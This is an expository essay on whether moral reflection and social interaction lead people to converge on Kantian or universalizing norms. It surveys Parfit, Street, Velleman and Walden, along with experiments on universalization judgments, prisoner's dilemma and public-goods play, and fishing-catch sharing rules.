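Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that three rival traditions support the same principles. He compared their followers to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. The first tradition is Kant's ethics, as Parfit revised it. The second is rule consequentialism, which holds that people should follow the principles whose acceptance by everyone would make things go best. The third is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

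The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and this gives each person a strong impartial reason to choose them.
4. No one has personal reasons that decisively outweigh this impartial reason.
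5. No significantly different principles are ones that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.

It follows that the principles everyone could rationally choose are the ones that make things go best, so Parfit's Kantian and the rule consequentialist agree. Parfit then argues that no one could reasonably reject these principles, because someone would have a stronger objection to any alternative, which means the contractualist accepts them too.

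The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. Suppose a rescuer can save either five strangers or one from drowning, and the principle that makes things go best requires her to save the five. The one who will drown has a powerful reason to want a different principle. Parfit holds that this person could rationally choose either to be saved or to have the five saved, and the argument requires only that the second choice be rational. The argument is less persuasive if the one is the chooser's child, since many people would say that a parent has decisive reason to want the child saved.

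Parfit's common principles also won't necessarily appeal to people who reason as Roemer's players do. In the unequal garden, the contributions that maximize the total payoff leave Ben worse off than he is in the Nash equilibrium. If he considers only his own preferences, as Roemer's players do, he would rather return to that equilibrium. On Parfit's view, he also has an impartial reason to welcome the change, because it helps Anna more than it hurts him.

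Parfit believes that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting. In his view, the victims' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop whether or not he cares about it, so Caligula is mistaken even though he is consistent. But this doesn't mean that further reflection would change his mind. People can continue to disagree about what they should do even if three theories agree about it.

Parfit separately claimed that people would come to have similar beliefs about what matters if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and was free from distorting influences. This is closer to what a theory of drift needs, but difficult to test. If Caligula meets the other conditions and still disagrees, a defender can say that some influence must be distorting his judgment. Unless there is a way to identify distortions without looking at people's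 conclusions, no disagreement could count against the claim.

### Street's alternative

Street denies that the ideally coherent Caligula is making a mistake. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) explains that, in her view, claims about what someone ought to do are true because of that agent's practical commitments. Kantian constructivists think that some moral conclusions follow from having any values at all. Street calls her position Humean, after David Hume, because she thinks a person's reasons depend on the particular values they start with. On her view, Caligula therefore has reason to torture people, although everyone else has reason to stop him.

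Street accepts this uncomfortable conclusion, but she thinks it seems worse than it is because readers picture a human being. The historical Caligula presumably had fears, friendships and a wish to be admired, and his cruelty would have conflicted with at least some of them. Someone who valued only suffering would be very alien. Evolution has given human beings many of the same concerns, such as caring for their children and returning favours, so reflection might lead them to similar values. *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure 2020) defends a version of Street's view that also gives a role to context and to what people share. Shared history could explain agreement within a community, but also disagreement between communities with different histories.

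Korsgaard and Street could therefore make the same prediction about nearly everyone alive, but for different reasons. Korsgaard's view implies that a person who ends up with monstrous values must have stopped reflecting too early or reasoned badly, while Street's allows that the person may have made no such mistake and just started from different values.

### How much the starting point matters

Street's question also arises for the method that most moral philosophers use, whose result John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, lists the usual steps. A person starts with some moral judgments, discards those that fail basic tests of logic and evidence, and looks for principles that would explain the rest. They then adjust the principles and judgments until the two are consistent, and finally make both fit their other theories about the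 world. The standard objection is that the method only makes the person's existing beliefs more orderly.

Suppose Clara approves of white lies, believes that one should never lie, and would lie to a murderer to save his victim. She is least sure about the white lies and surest about the murderer. Whenever she notices that two of her views conflict, she drops the one she is less sure of.

If she thinks about white lies first, she sees that they conflict with "never lie" and stops approving of them. When she then thinks about the murderer, she gives up "never lie" but still disapproves of white lies, although she no longer holds the principle that made her disapprove. If she thinks about the murderer first, she gives up "never lie" at once and goes on approving of white lies, so she reaches a different set of views that is also consistent.

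A more careful Clara would go back and ask whether she still had any reason to reject white lies. Her conclusions would then no longer depend on the order in which she thought about things, but they would still depend on what she was most confident about. If she had been most confident that one should never lie, she would have told the murderer the truth, as Kant notoriously said one should. Two people with the same three starting views but different degrees of confidence in them can therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

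Philosophers who defend the method usually recommend a "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and background theories, such as those about psychology or how societies work. This gives Clara more chances to find that she was wrong. But when a theory conflicts with one of her judgments, her decision about what to do still depends on which of them she trusts more.

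Another response is to involve more people. Cunningham argues that Rawls always intended this, and that he saw justification as a conversation that includes every point of view and favours none in advance. Such a conversation can correct one person's peculiarities, but it does less to correct a bias that everyone in it shares, and Caligula could take part without changing his mind.

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks the method works well only for certain subjects, and that it suits grammar best. Linguists collect native speakers' judgments about sentences, look for rules that fit most of them, and overrule a few. This makes sense because a language works as a means of communication only if its speakers mostly agree on how to use it. English speakers therefore can't nearly all be wrong about English, whereas nearly everyone in a population might be wrong about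 slavery.

The objection can also understate how much reflection changes people's views. Millgram finds that most people's considered positions, including his own, don't hold up under questioning. He also cites Friedrich Nietzsche's idea that values overcome themselves, as when someone who has learned to be honest about everything starts to question whether honesty is worthwhile. Reflection can therefore change people's views a great deal, but not necessarily in the same direction. An equilibrium also need not be a good outcome. *Language Heedless of Logic* (2014) points out that an equilibrium in a game can be unfair, or even bad for everyone.

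### Velleman on making sense to one another

J. David Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009) considers people who have to live together as well as think. Velleman begins with someone who sobs uncontrollably, then regains control and settles down to have a good cry. He suggests that the person now knows what the tears are about and goes on crying because it makes sense to. He thinks this difference separates actions from mere behaviour. In his view, an action has an ordinary motive, such as grief or hunger, but is also guided by the aim of doing what one can understand oneself doing.

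What it makes sense for one person to do depends on what others do. For example, holding out a hand is a greeting only where people shake hands. Velleman compares a society to a troupe of improvising actors who work out scenarios they can all rely on. In *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), he says his book suggests that the demands of improvising together will give a shared way of life the shape of a morality. Clark notes that Velleman expects this only "in the very long run", and describes the conclusion as the claim that practical reason is "pro-moral".

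Such a drift is easy to imagine. An honest person doesn't have to remember which story he told to which neighbour. A rule that applies to everybody is also easier to learn and to predict than one with many exceptions.

But "masters command and servants obey" is just as easy to understand. Caligula's cruelty makes complete sense to him, given what he wants, and he could find scenarios that make it intelligible to others too. The Romans held gladiatorial fights for more than six hundred years, and the fighters, the crowds and the emperors all understood their roles. Velleman therefore needs a further reason to think that scenarios become kinder or fairer as they become easier to share.

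Clark raises a different problem. Velleman tries to explain how morality can be objective even though a person's reasons depend on their motives, by arguing that everyone who acts shares at least one motive, the aim of making sense. Clark replies that this doesn't follow from Velleman's account of action. Anyone looking for their keys must want to find their keys, and anyone looking for their dog must want to find their dog, but there needn't be one thing that everyone who searches wants to find. Similarly, a cook making shrimp Alfredo may aim to make sense of what he is doing with the shrimp without having any general aim of making sense. If so, each action has its own aim of this kind, and there needn't be one that all agents share.

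Velleman answers that Clark has added something to his theory. Before the cook decided what to cook, he was looking for whichever of several possible actions made the most sense. An aim that concerned only shrimp couldn't have guided that choice, so the cook didn't start with one. Velleman compares this to belief. As soon as a person wonders whether something is true, they aim to believe it only if it is, whatever the subject.

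The reply seems right about choosing, since it is hard to compare two courses of action without an aim that applies to both. But Clark also points out that a shared aim makes shared reasons possible without guaranteeing them. If what makes sense for a person always depends on desires they happen to have, then Caligula and his victims can share the aim and still have no reason in common.

Clark adds in a footnote that the argument about drift might succeed even if there are no universal reasons. People with different desires who need to understand themselves and one another might gradually acquire desires that favour acting morally. That would be a fact about how desires change, which an analysis of what action is can't establish.

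Velleman cites decades of experiments in which people came to believe things that researchers had induced them to say, or to want things that researchers had induced them to choose. He takes these results to show that people are strongly motivated to keep their attitudes in line with their behaviour. But such a motive would reinforce whatever people were already doing, so somebody who grew up applauding at the arena would tend to come to like the arena.

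### Velleman's later relativism

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), Velleman no longer describes norms as tending in a single direction. As Sarkissian (2022) sets out the argument in *Well functioning daos and moral relativism*, people want to live as persons among other persons, which requires them to interpret one another. They therefore converge on a stock of ordinary things to do, think and feel, which Velleman calls "doables". A person can depart from some of these, but not from most of them without becoming unintelligible. Different communities settle on different stocks, and each stock binds only the people who live by it.

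Velleman thinks that two norms, charity and generosity, hold everywhere because no one could interpret anyone without them. Charity means interpreting other people in ways that make sense of them, and generosity means making oneself easy to interpret. Despite their names, neither requires much kindness, since an executioner and a condemned man can understand each other fully.

Sarkissian infers a third norm, that people should preserve the norms they already have, and illustrates it with a passage from the *Analects* of Confucius. Confucius accepts a change from hemp ceremonial hats to silk ones, because people made it for economic reasons and it doesn't affect what the ritual means. But he rejects the new habit of bowing after climbing the temple steps, because people bow at the bottom to ask permission to go up, and bowing at the top presumes it. Communities that behave like this will absorb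 small disturbances and resist larger ones, as a system does near an attractor. However, they resist a change because it would confuse people, which is a different question from whether they would like everyone to make it.

Velleman answers the objection one might raise that being understood is an arbitrary basis for morality. He argues that we interpret people's actions by looking for their reasons, so whatever makes someone responsive to reasons also makes them responsive to the considerations that others would use to interpret them. This explains why the two kinds of responsiveness go together, but not why the resulting reasons should be strong. Sarkissian notes that if norms bind people through their desire to be interpretable, their force seems to depend on the strength of that desire. Caligula's army lets him get by without caring much whether others understand him, so such norms may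 bind him only weakly.

The two books may be compatible, since the same motive could operate everywhere and lead to different places. Velleman also says that moralities can be ranked by how well they enable people to understand one another, though Sarkissian uses the Confucian example to question this. However, the claim that ways of life become increasingly moral requires a single standard of what counts as moral, and Velleman now holds that relativism rules out any universal definition of morality.

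### Local and global equilibria

Walden tries to keep both the variety and the common destination. He treats Kant's realm of ends as the ideal end point of a process in which everyone watches what other people do and forms a theory of which actions make sense. They check their own plans against the theory and then act, which gives everyone else something new to explain. The process is in equilibrium when nobody has to revise their theory to account for what anybody does.

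In Walden's account, someone who acts on a principle also proposes it as a law. When a man called Tex rides a mechanical bull to impress a woman, he offers bull-riding as an example of a sensible way to court someone. The proposal succeeds if other people treat it as sensible, and fails if they can explain it only as a kind of madness. Walden identifies this negotiation with the lawmaking that Kant imagined in the realm of ends.

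The negotiation can end differently in different places. In P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels about English gentlemen, no one would understand a man who murdered a friend for money, but people constantly lie to get out of engagements. In the corrupt mining town of Dashiell Hammett's *Red Harvest*, everyone understands killing for money, but no one would understand lying to a loyal friend over something small. Walden calls these local equilibria. They persist because anyone who deviates meets bewilderment or disapproval.

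A person can be at a fixed point when their community is at a different one or at none. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, she may have been entirely settled in her own mind, but her action didn't fit the pattern white Montgomery enforced. The reverse happens to a lovesick pupil in one of Walden's examples. She is waiting outside a classroom in a sailor suit, ready to sing to a classmate, when she realises she would find this baffling in anyone else. She gives up the plan because it has no place in the theory of conduct she shares with others.

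Walden compares a community at a local equilibrium to a stick that a back current has pinned against a riverbank. The stick would be more stable in the open sea, which represents the realm of ends, or what Walden calls the global equilibrium. But every nearby position is less stable than the one it is in. A passing bear might knock the stick loose, much as Rosa Parks moved Montgomery out of its local equilibrium.

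Walden explains why people ought to leave the bank by appealing to reason's demand for systematic unity, which also makes scientists prefer one general theory to several disconnected ones. He thinks every community of agents is already committed to this demand, whatever else its members believe, because agents are creatures who can govern their conduct by reflection. Caligula's Rome would then be unstable by its own standards, because the actions and outlooks of too many of its people clash.

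The weak point is the assumption that reflection leads everyone to the same place. Hammett's town could become more systematic if its people stopped killing for money, or if they gave up their remaining scruples about loyalty and treated betrayal as normal too. Either change would remove a tension, but they lead in opposite directions. Hammett's own solution, as Walden notes, is to restore order under a single ruthless town elder. Rome might likewise become more unified if Caligula's subjects learned to see their suffering as natural.

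Walden takes up a version of this worry from Max Horkheimer, a founder of critical theory, which studies how social arrangements shape people's beliefs. Horkheimer argued that Kant's test can't work in an economy where individual interests and the general interest coincide only by chance. He proposed research that would free people from their society's ideology by showing them how the society actually works. If he was right, discussion can't lead people out of a local equilibrium until they understand the social arrangements they live under.

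Walden also concedes that human beings could never reach the realm of ends, and he doubts that they can entirely remove path dependence. Where a community ends up may therefore depend partly on the route it took, so two communities could keep improving by his standard and never reach the same norms.

### What argument can establish about basins

A philosophical argument could in principle settle whether reflection leads everyone to the same place, without any evidence about actual people. If Korsgaard's argument worked, every possible agent would be rationally committed to the same moral conclusion, and anyone who reflected fully and correctly would reach it. But one possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent, so the ideally coherent Caligula doesn't have to exist. If his values are consistent, and no sound argument shows that acting for reasons commits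 him to more than consistency, then reflection has at least one fixed point outside morality.

The possibility he raises leaves open how many people are near that point. The stag hunt model specified how people change their behaviour, so the size of each basin could be calculated. Nobody has specified reflection this exactly. As Clara's case shows, we would need to know, among other things, what people are most sure of and whether they return to views they have dropped. For a community, we would also need to know whose disagreement people take seriously. These facts could differ between two populations that use the same method.

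People can also change how they reflect. Philosophers normally treat reflective equilibrium as a sign that a set of views is in good order. Millgram proposes treating it as a cue to try out opposing views, perhaps tentatively, as if they were one's own. Someone who did this regularly might escape from a local equilibrium that ordinary reflection would never have disturbed. But the views that survive repeated disruption are the ones hardest to dislodge, and these might include a creed that teaches its followers to distrust everyone who questions it, as well as a considered concern for other people.

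## Experiments on people: universalizing in moral judgment and in games

The arguments about reflection rest on the assumption that people can ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and that they care about the answer. Psychologists can test this, but they have to be careful, because most acts that would be terrible if everyone did them are also bad when one person does them. Someone who condemns robbery, for example, may be thinking only of the victim.

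Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, avoided this problem by asking about acts that harm nobody when a few people do them but harm everybody when many do. In their main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if one or two people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows from asking all the others that none of them will.

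Some participants read that the others weren't interested because they had enough fish. The rest read that all 19 would have liked to use the hook but had decided not to, to protect the lake. John's hook does no damage in either version, and the community has no rule against it. Yet 76% of participants judged his plan acceptable when nobody else wanted the hook, compared with only 44% when everybody else did.

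### How the model works

Levine and colleagues suggest that people judge an act by imagining everyone feeling free to perform it, rather than everyone performing it. If they imagined everyone performing it, they would have to judge becoming a dentist wrong, because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. But few people want to be dentists, so the freedom to become one does no harm.

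Let n be the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and let U(n) measure how well things go for the group when n people act. In the model, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(0) − U(n) is the damage that would result if everyone were free to do the act. The number τ measures how strongly this damage affects the judgment, and β measures how inclined people are to condemn the act when there is no damage.

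Other ways of judging John lead to different predictions. Someone who looks only at actual results will approve of John using the hook, no matter what the others want. A pessimist who expects the others to use the hook too will worry when John's hook might be the one that destroys the fish, but not when 19 other people are going to destroy them anyway.

| How people judge John | No one else wants the hook | Five others want it | All 19 others want it |
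|---|---|---|---|
| By what his hook will do | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| By what it will do if the others give in | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| By what would happen if everyone felt free | Acceptable | Doubtful | Wrong |

Another possible explanation is that when nineteen people want something but refrain from it, participants infer that the community disapproves of it. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a version in which all the others refrained out of attachment to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use of the hook would harm the fish. John's plan was acceptable to 51% of participants when heavy use would harm the fish and to 93% when it wouldn't. The others' disapproval was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

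The researchers excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including 394 of 1,000 in the first experiment and 181 of 431 in the second. The remaining participants are therefore more likely to have accepted that John's hook was harmless, but the percentages apply only to people who follow such stories closely.

### How many people do it

In a further experiment, each participant judged John's plan six times, with the number of interested people ranging from 0 to 19. Half of the 700 people recruited passed the checks. Of these, 55% always found the plan acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish began to be in danger. This point came earlier in one version of the story than in the other, and the model fitted both versions with the same τ and β. However, the researchers fitted it only to the 27%, so the good fit shows only how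 those people judge.

Some of those who always condemned John may have doubted the story. About 15% of a separate group, asked how well things would go, thought that even one person using the hook would leave the fishermen worse off.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people usually learn to universalize only as adults, after studying moral philosophy. Levine and colleagues told 191 children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve when no other child wanted a stone than when every other child did. But four fifths of those who heard both kinds of story gave the same answer each time. Among the rest, 26 changed their answers in the direction the theory predicts and 11 in the opposite direction. This is evidence that some young children universalize, though it is much weaker than the evidence for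 adults.

### Whose interests count

Roemer's Kantian player asks which common action would be best for herself. Levine and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by making John a tour boat operator who wants to use a new motor oil that would raise his profits. The fishermen could profit from it too, but if they all used it the fish would die. John doesn't need the fish, so he would be better off if everyone used the oil than if nobody did.

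Participants still objected. When the fishermen had no interest in the oil, 71% of participants found John's plan acceptable, but only 42% did when all the fishermen wanted it. Participants were thinking about everyone who used the lake, not only about what John would want everyone to do.

This story has no simple Kantian equilibrium if the choice is between using the oil and not using it, because John would like everyone to use it and the fishermen would like nobody to. Most participants nevertheless condemned the plan when all the fishermen wanted the oil, so their judgments can't have come from finding an equilibrium in Roemer's sense. A person would reach that verdict by weighing the total harm and benefit of a general permission, or by imagining what John and the fishermen would agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews research on this second way of thinking,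 called virtual bargaining, and treats universalization as a separate process.

In the original fishing story, where everyone is in the same position, a ban on the hook is a simple Kantian equilibrium. But it isn't Pareto efficient, because John could use the hook without making anybody worse off. Roemer's efficiency theorem doesn't apply, since it requires every extra hook to hurt the others and the first two don't. The community could do better by drawing lots for two hooks than by banning them. If norms drift toward what people approve of when they universalize, they may therefore drift toward bans that are stricter than necessary.

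### Jumping the queue

Participants in the fishing experiments learned from the story what would happen if many people used the hook, but in ordinary life people have to work this out for themselves. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed participants short videos of a game in which eight characters queue to collect water and one leaves the queue to head straight for the water. The 39 maps differed in how many water sources they had and how much room there was to reach them.

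The researchers simulated what would happen on each map if every character took the shortest route to the water, and compared the total time with that of an orderly queue. On an open map with several wells, leaving the queue can save everyone time. On a map with one narrow path, the characters collide and everyone has to wait. In one video of a narrow-path map, participants thought it wrong for a character to slip in front of the others, even though this shortened the total time, made the finishing times more equal and did little harm to anyone.

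Forty-nine people rated how acceptable each character's behaviour was. A statistical model predicted their average ratings from the simulated result of everyone leaving the queue and four measures of the actual result. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.89, and it fell to 0.84 without the simulated result. The improvement is small because the measures overlap. On maps where everyone could safely leave the queue, one person often can too.

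When each participant was analyzed separately, 64% had ratings that depended detectably on what would happen if everyone left the queue. This is far more than the 27% in the fishing study, but the two figures come from different tests, and neither is an estimate of how often people universalize in daily life.

Another 50 people estimated directly how things would go if everyone felt free to leave the queue. Their answers agreed well with the simulations, but varied with how the one queue-jumper in the video had fared, even when the map stayed the same. So people may imagine what would happen if everyone did it partly by generalizing from the one case they have seen.

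Nearly all these participants had grown up in the United States. *How universal is universalization?* used a similar video game with 2,652 people in 20 countries and found that universalization affected judgments in every country, though more strongly in some than in others. This is good evidence that the way of thinking is widespread. People in different countries may still reach different verdicts, because they may give different weight to other considerations, such as respect for rules in general.

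### From judging to paying

Participants who judged John had no money at stake, but those in Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, did. They played a prisoner's dilemma once with an anonymous partner. Each got €10 if both cooperated and €6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €15 and the cooperator €1. The instructions called the options "circle" and "square" to avoid suggesting which one was nice.

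Thirteen of the 46 participants, or 28%, cooperated. Another 20 people faced the same table of earnings, but with the temperature in Istanbul in place of a partner. All of them chose the option that paid €5 more whatever the temperature, and 17 gave that as their reason. The cooperators in the first group therefore probably understood the table and cared that their partner was a person.

Cooperators in this and related experiments chose their reasons from a list of five. The most common reason was that their joint earnings would be higher, and the second was that cooperating was the choice they would like everybody to make. Few said that they liked helping others at their own expense or that taking advantage of people was wrong. But both of the common reasons favor cooperating here, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre say that their experiments can't easily separate Kantian reasoning from an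 ordinary concern for efficiency or fairness.

An altruist and Homo moralis are hard to tell apart because, as in the garden, the two motives lead to the same choice at the same strength. Cooperating costs a player €5 and gives her partner €9. An altruist who gives her partner's earnings a weight a, compared with 1 for her own, cooperates if 9a > 5, or a > 5/9. Homo moralis gives weight κ to what she would earn if others acted as she does, and 1 − κ to what she actually earns. Each player gains €4 if both cooperate, so Homo moralis cooperates if 4κ > 5(1 − κ), or κ > 5/9.

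Neither motive depends on what the partner is likely to do, because cooperating costs €5 whatever the partner does. Yet when Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre assured participants that their partner was cooperating, 49% cooperated instead of 28%. Trust, or the fear of ending up with €1 while a stranger took €15, must have affected some people's choices. This fits Roemer's view that people ask the Kantian question only when they expect others to ask it too, but it also fits a dislike of being cheated. Even with the risk removed, about half took the extra €5.

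### How a design can separate the motives

Choices that affect someone who can't respond also do little to distinguish Homo moralis from an altruist. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people may take €5 at a cost of €9 to the other. Homo moralis considers that if the other person followed the same rule as she does, she would be equally likely to gain €5 or lose €9. She leaves the money if κ is above 5/9, and an altruist does the same if a is above 5/9.

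Ingela Alger and José Ignacio Rivero-Wildemauwe studied a choice of this sort, whether to "sell a lemon" to a buyer who would be worse off. They described the choice to some people as a market sale and to others in neutral terms, and they varied how obvious it was that the roles could have been reversed. Making this possibility more obvious doesn't change what either side earns, so it should matter more to people who universalize than to those who simply care about the buyer's earnings.

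Games in which one player moves first are more revealing. Suppose the partners in the prisoner's dilemma above take turns, and each must say in advance what she would do if she moved first, if her partner moved first and cooperated, and if her partner moved first and defected.

| Motive | Reply to a partner who cooperated | Reply to a partner who defected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Defect | Defect |
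| Strong altruism (a above 5/9) | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Wish to return like for like | Cooperate | Defect |
| Strong dislike of unequal earnings | Cooperate | Defect |
| Almost purely Kantian | Cooperate | Defect |

The altruist's calculation is the same whatever her partner has done, so she cooperates even with a defector. The Kantian chooses a whole plan that she would like everyone to follow. If everyone followed it, nobody would defect first, so the plan would do equally well whatever reply to a defector it included. Even a little self-interest then leads her to defect in return.

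This separates Kantians from altruists, but not from people who reciprocate or dislike inequality. The opening move can help distinguish them, because an almost pure Kantian cooperates first even if she doubts that her partner will reciprocate, while someone who dislikes being cheated won't risk it. However, a selfish person may also cooperate first if she thinks she will earn more that way. With these earnings, she does earn more if cooperating first raises the chance that her partner cooperates by more than 56 percentage points. To tell a Kantian from a selfish person, an observer therefore has to know what the first player expects.

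For this reason, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked all participants what they thought others would do as second movers, and also had them choose for both roles. They then compared how well six theories of people's motives explained the choices. Some theories did clearly better than others, even after the researchers corrected for the advantage that more adjustable numbers give a theory in fitting data.

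### Estimates of the Kantian weight

A single game can only show whether a person's κ is above or below some value. Researchers can estimate several motives together by observing the same people in many games with different payoffs. Van Leeuwen and Alger did this in the laboratory for *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), estimating how much participants disliked earning less than their partner, how much they disliked earning more, and how much weight they gave to the Kantian question.

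Individuals differed considerably. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted them statistically into types, two or three types described them well, and every type showed some Kantian concern. The types differed in whether people also disliked being behind their partners, being ahead of them, or both. Van Leeuwen and Alger's 2021 draft had two types, one combining Kantian concern with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite. The two versions described people's attitudes to their partners differently, but both found Kantian concern in every type.

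This is the most direct evidence that some κ above zero helps describe how people play. It also shows that a Kantian motive needn't come with goodwill. A spiteful person can ask what she would like everyone to do and still enjoy seeing her partner do badly.

The result is a little awkward for the theory that inspired it, because Alger and Weibull predict that selection will bring κ into line with assortativity, which is zero when an experimenter pairs people at random. Participants may have brought to the laboratory a habit they formed among relatives and neighbours, in which case the estimates reflect their past dealings and might change if people spent long enough among strangers. κ may also partly reflect a motive that the statistical model leaves out. The estimates show that people choose as if they gave some weight to the Kantian question, but they may never have asked it.

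### What happens over rounds

Experiments with repeated play come closer to testing whether conduct drifts. In the usual public-goods game, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 and gives the other three a total of 1.2. If nobody contributes, each person ends up with 20. In the simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone contributes all 20 tokens and ends up with 32.

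Homo moralis contributes everything in every round if κ is above one half and nothing if it is below, whatever the others do. But in a 1995 survey of such experiments, the economist John Ledyard reported that real people typically begin by contributing about half and give less as the rounds go on. By the last round many contribute nothing, so groups left to themselves in this game move away from the Kantian outcome.

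Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found a likely reason in 2001. They asked 44 people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing regardless of what others gave. Most of the conditional cooperators also gave slightly less than the average they were responding to.

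That small shortfall compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose everyone in a group starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round they are giving 3.9 each, although nobody is a free rider. If they matched the others exactly, they would stay at 10, or at any other common contribution they started from, such as 2 or 20. Every common contribution would then be a fixed point, and none would be an attractor. So conditional cooperation can preserve a Kantian outcome, but it doesn't lead people to one.

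In an experiment that James Andreoni published in 1988, contributions rose again when he unexpectedly restarted the game, which suggests that people weren't just learning which choice pays best. Alger and Lehmann point out that such learning, whether by imitation or from experience, tends to lead to Nash equilibria. But people who had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay would have had no reason to start again. They seem to have lost confidence in the others, and the restart partly restored it.

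Confusion may also play a part. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported in 2016 that people also matched the contributions of computers, which gain nothing from being treated fairly. It is therefore risky to assume that every conditional cooperator has a moral motive. The Istanbul experiment had the opposite result, perhaps because its two options were much easier to understand than a choice among 21 contributions.

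### Punishment and talk

The direction of change can reverse when people are able to punish one another. In experiments that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, group members could see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions then rose over the rounds instead of falling, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the full amount, which is the Kantian outcome.

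But punishment doesn't inherently favour the Kantian outcome. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same kind of experiment in 16 cities around the world. In some, people often punished those who had contributed more than they had, and being able to punish increased cooperation much less. This resembles the imaginary village that penalized hard workers in the garden.

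Talking helps people cooperate even when nobody can enforce their promises. In laboratory experiments by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992, people drew on a shared resource that they could easily overuse. Groups that could talk before each round obtained most of the possible gains, even though there was no penalty for breaking a promise and a selfish player has no reason to keep one in the last round.

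It is hard to say why conversation works because it has several effects at once. People can discover which common action they would all prefer, which is the Kantian question. They also learn what to expect from the others, and those who make promises may feel bound by them. An experimenter could separate some of these effects by telling silent groups which contribution would be best for everyone. If these groups did as well as groups that talked, the main obstacle would be working out the answer, but if they did worse, promises or trust would matter more.

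### From one measurement to a tendency

Most of the evidence that people universalize comes from single-session experiments. They can show that a motive exists and roughly how common it is, but not whether it is becoming more common. If 28% of people cooperate today, the figure could be rising from 10%, falling from 60% or holding steady. The 27% whose judgments depended on the danger to the fish might have come to universalize through reflection, or they might have judged this way since childhood.

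If experience and reflection steadily led children toward universalizing, older children should distinguish the two stories about the stones more sharply than younger ones. Levine and colleagues found no detectable effect of age between 4 and 11. This evidence is indirect, though, and so few children changed their answers that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The age range also leaves out most of a person's life.

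Over longer periods, Levine and colleagues expect evolution to produce norms that are stable against individual cheating and, other things being equal, to favour the stable norm that benefits the group most. This is close to the claim about interaction, but it rests on models of evolution, not on their experiments. In the stag hunt, other models of the same general kind favoured the safer norm over the more beneficial one.

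The public-goods game could test this more directly. An experimenter could get some groups used to contributing 5 tokens and others used to contributing 15, then let all of them discuss what the rule should be. If both sets of groups moved to 20 and returned there after a few people lapsed, the Kantian outcome would be an attractor under those conditions. They might instead compromise at 10, or each set might defend the rule it was used to.

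## Institutions and public conduct: what is observed outside the laboratory

An institution consists of rules and what people do under them, and either could be a Kantian equilibrium. In a fishing village where everyone keeps their own catch, the villagers' conduct is a Kantian equilibrium if nobody would like everyone to fish more or less. The rule is one if nobody would like the village to switch to another rule, such as pooling the catch and dividing it equally. Someone with a slow boat might be content with how much everyone fishes but still want to pool the catch, so the conduct can be a Kantian equilibrium even when the rule isn't.

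### Sharing the catch

The rule for sharing also affects which kind of Kantian reasoning works. Suppose Anna and Ben fish the same lake with efforts E1 and E2, which add up to E. Together they catch 12E − E² fish, so each extra unit of effort brings in less than the last. Anna's effort is as bad for her as losing E1² fish. Ben is stronger, so his effort is as bad for him as losing E2²/3 fish. Their combined payoff, the catch minus these losses, is highest at 28.8 fish, when Anna's effort is 1.2 and Ben's is 3.6.

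| How they share the fish | How they choose | Total effort | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By effort | Nash | 5.79 | 8.56 | 18.49 | 27.05 |
| By effort | Multiplicative Kantian | 4.80 | 7.20 | 21.60 | 28.80 |
| By effort | Additive Kantian | 4.62 | 10.22 | 17.89 | 28.12 |
| Equally | Nash | 4.00 | 15.00 | 13.00 | 28.00 |
| Equally | Multiplicative Kantian | 4.73 | 14.20 | 14.20 | 28.39 |
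| Equally | Additive Kantian | 4.80 | 15.84 | 12.96 | 28.80 |

Under Nash play, Anna and Ben fish too much if each keeps their own catch and too little if they divide it equally. Multiplicative reasoning corrects the overfishing exactly. If both raise their effort by 1%, Anna's share of the catch stays the same, so she weighs her extra work against the fish it adds. If both add an hour instead, her share rises because she was working less than Ben, and this distorts her answer. Additive reasoning gives the right answer under equal division. When both add an hour, she gets half of what the two extra hours produce, which is what one hour adds to the catch.

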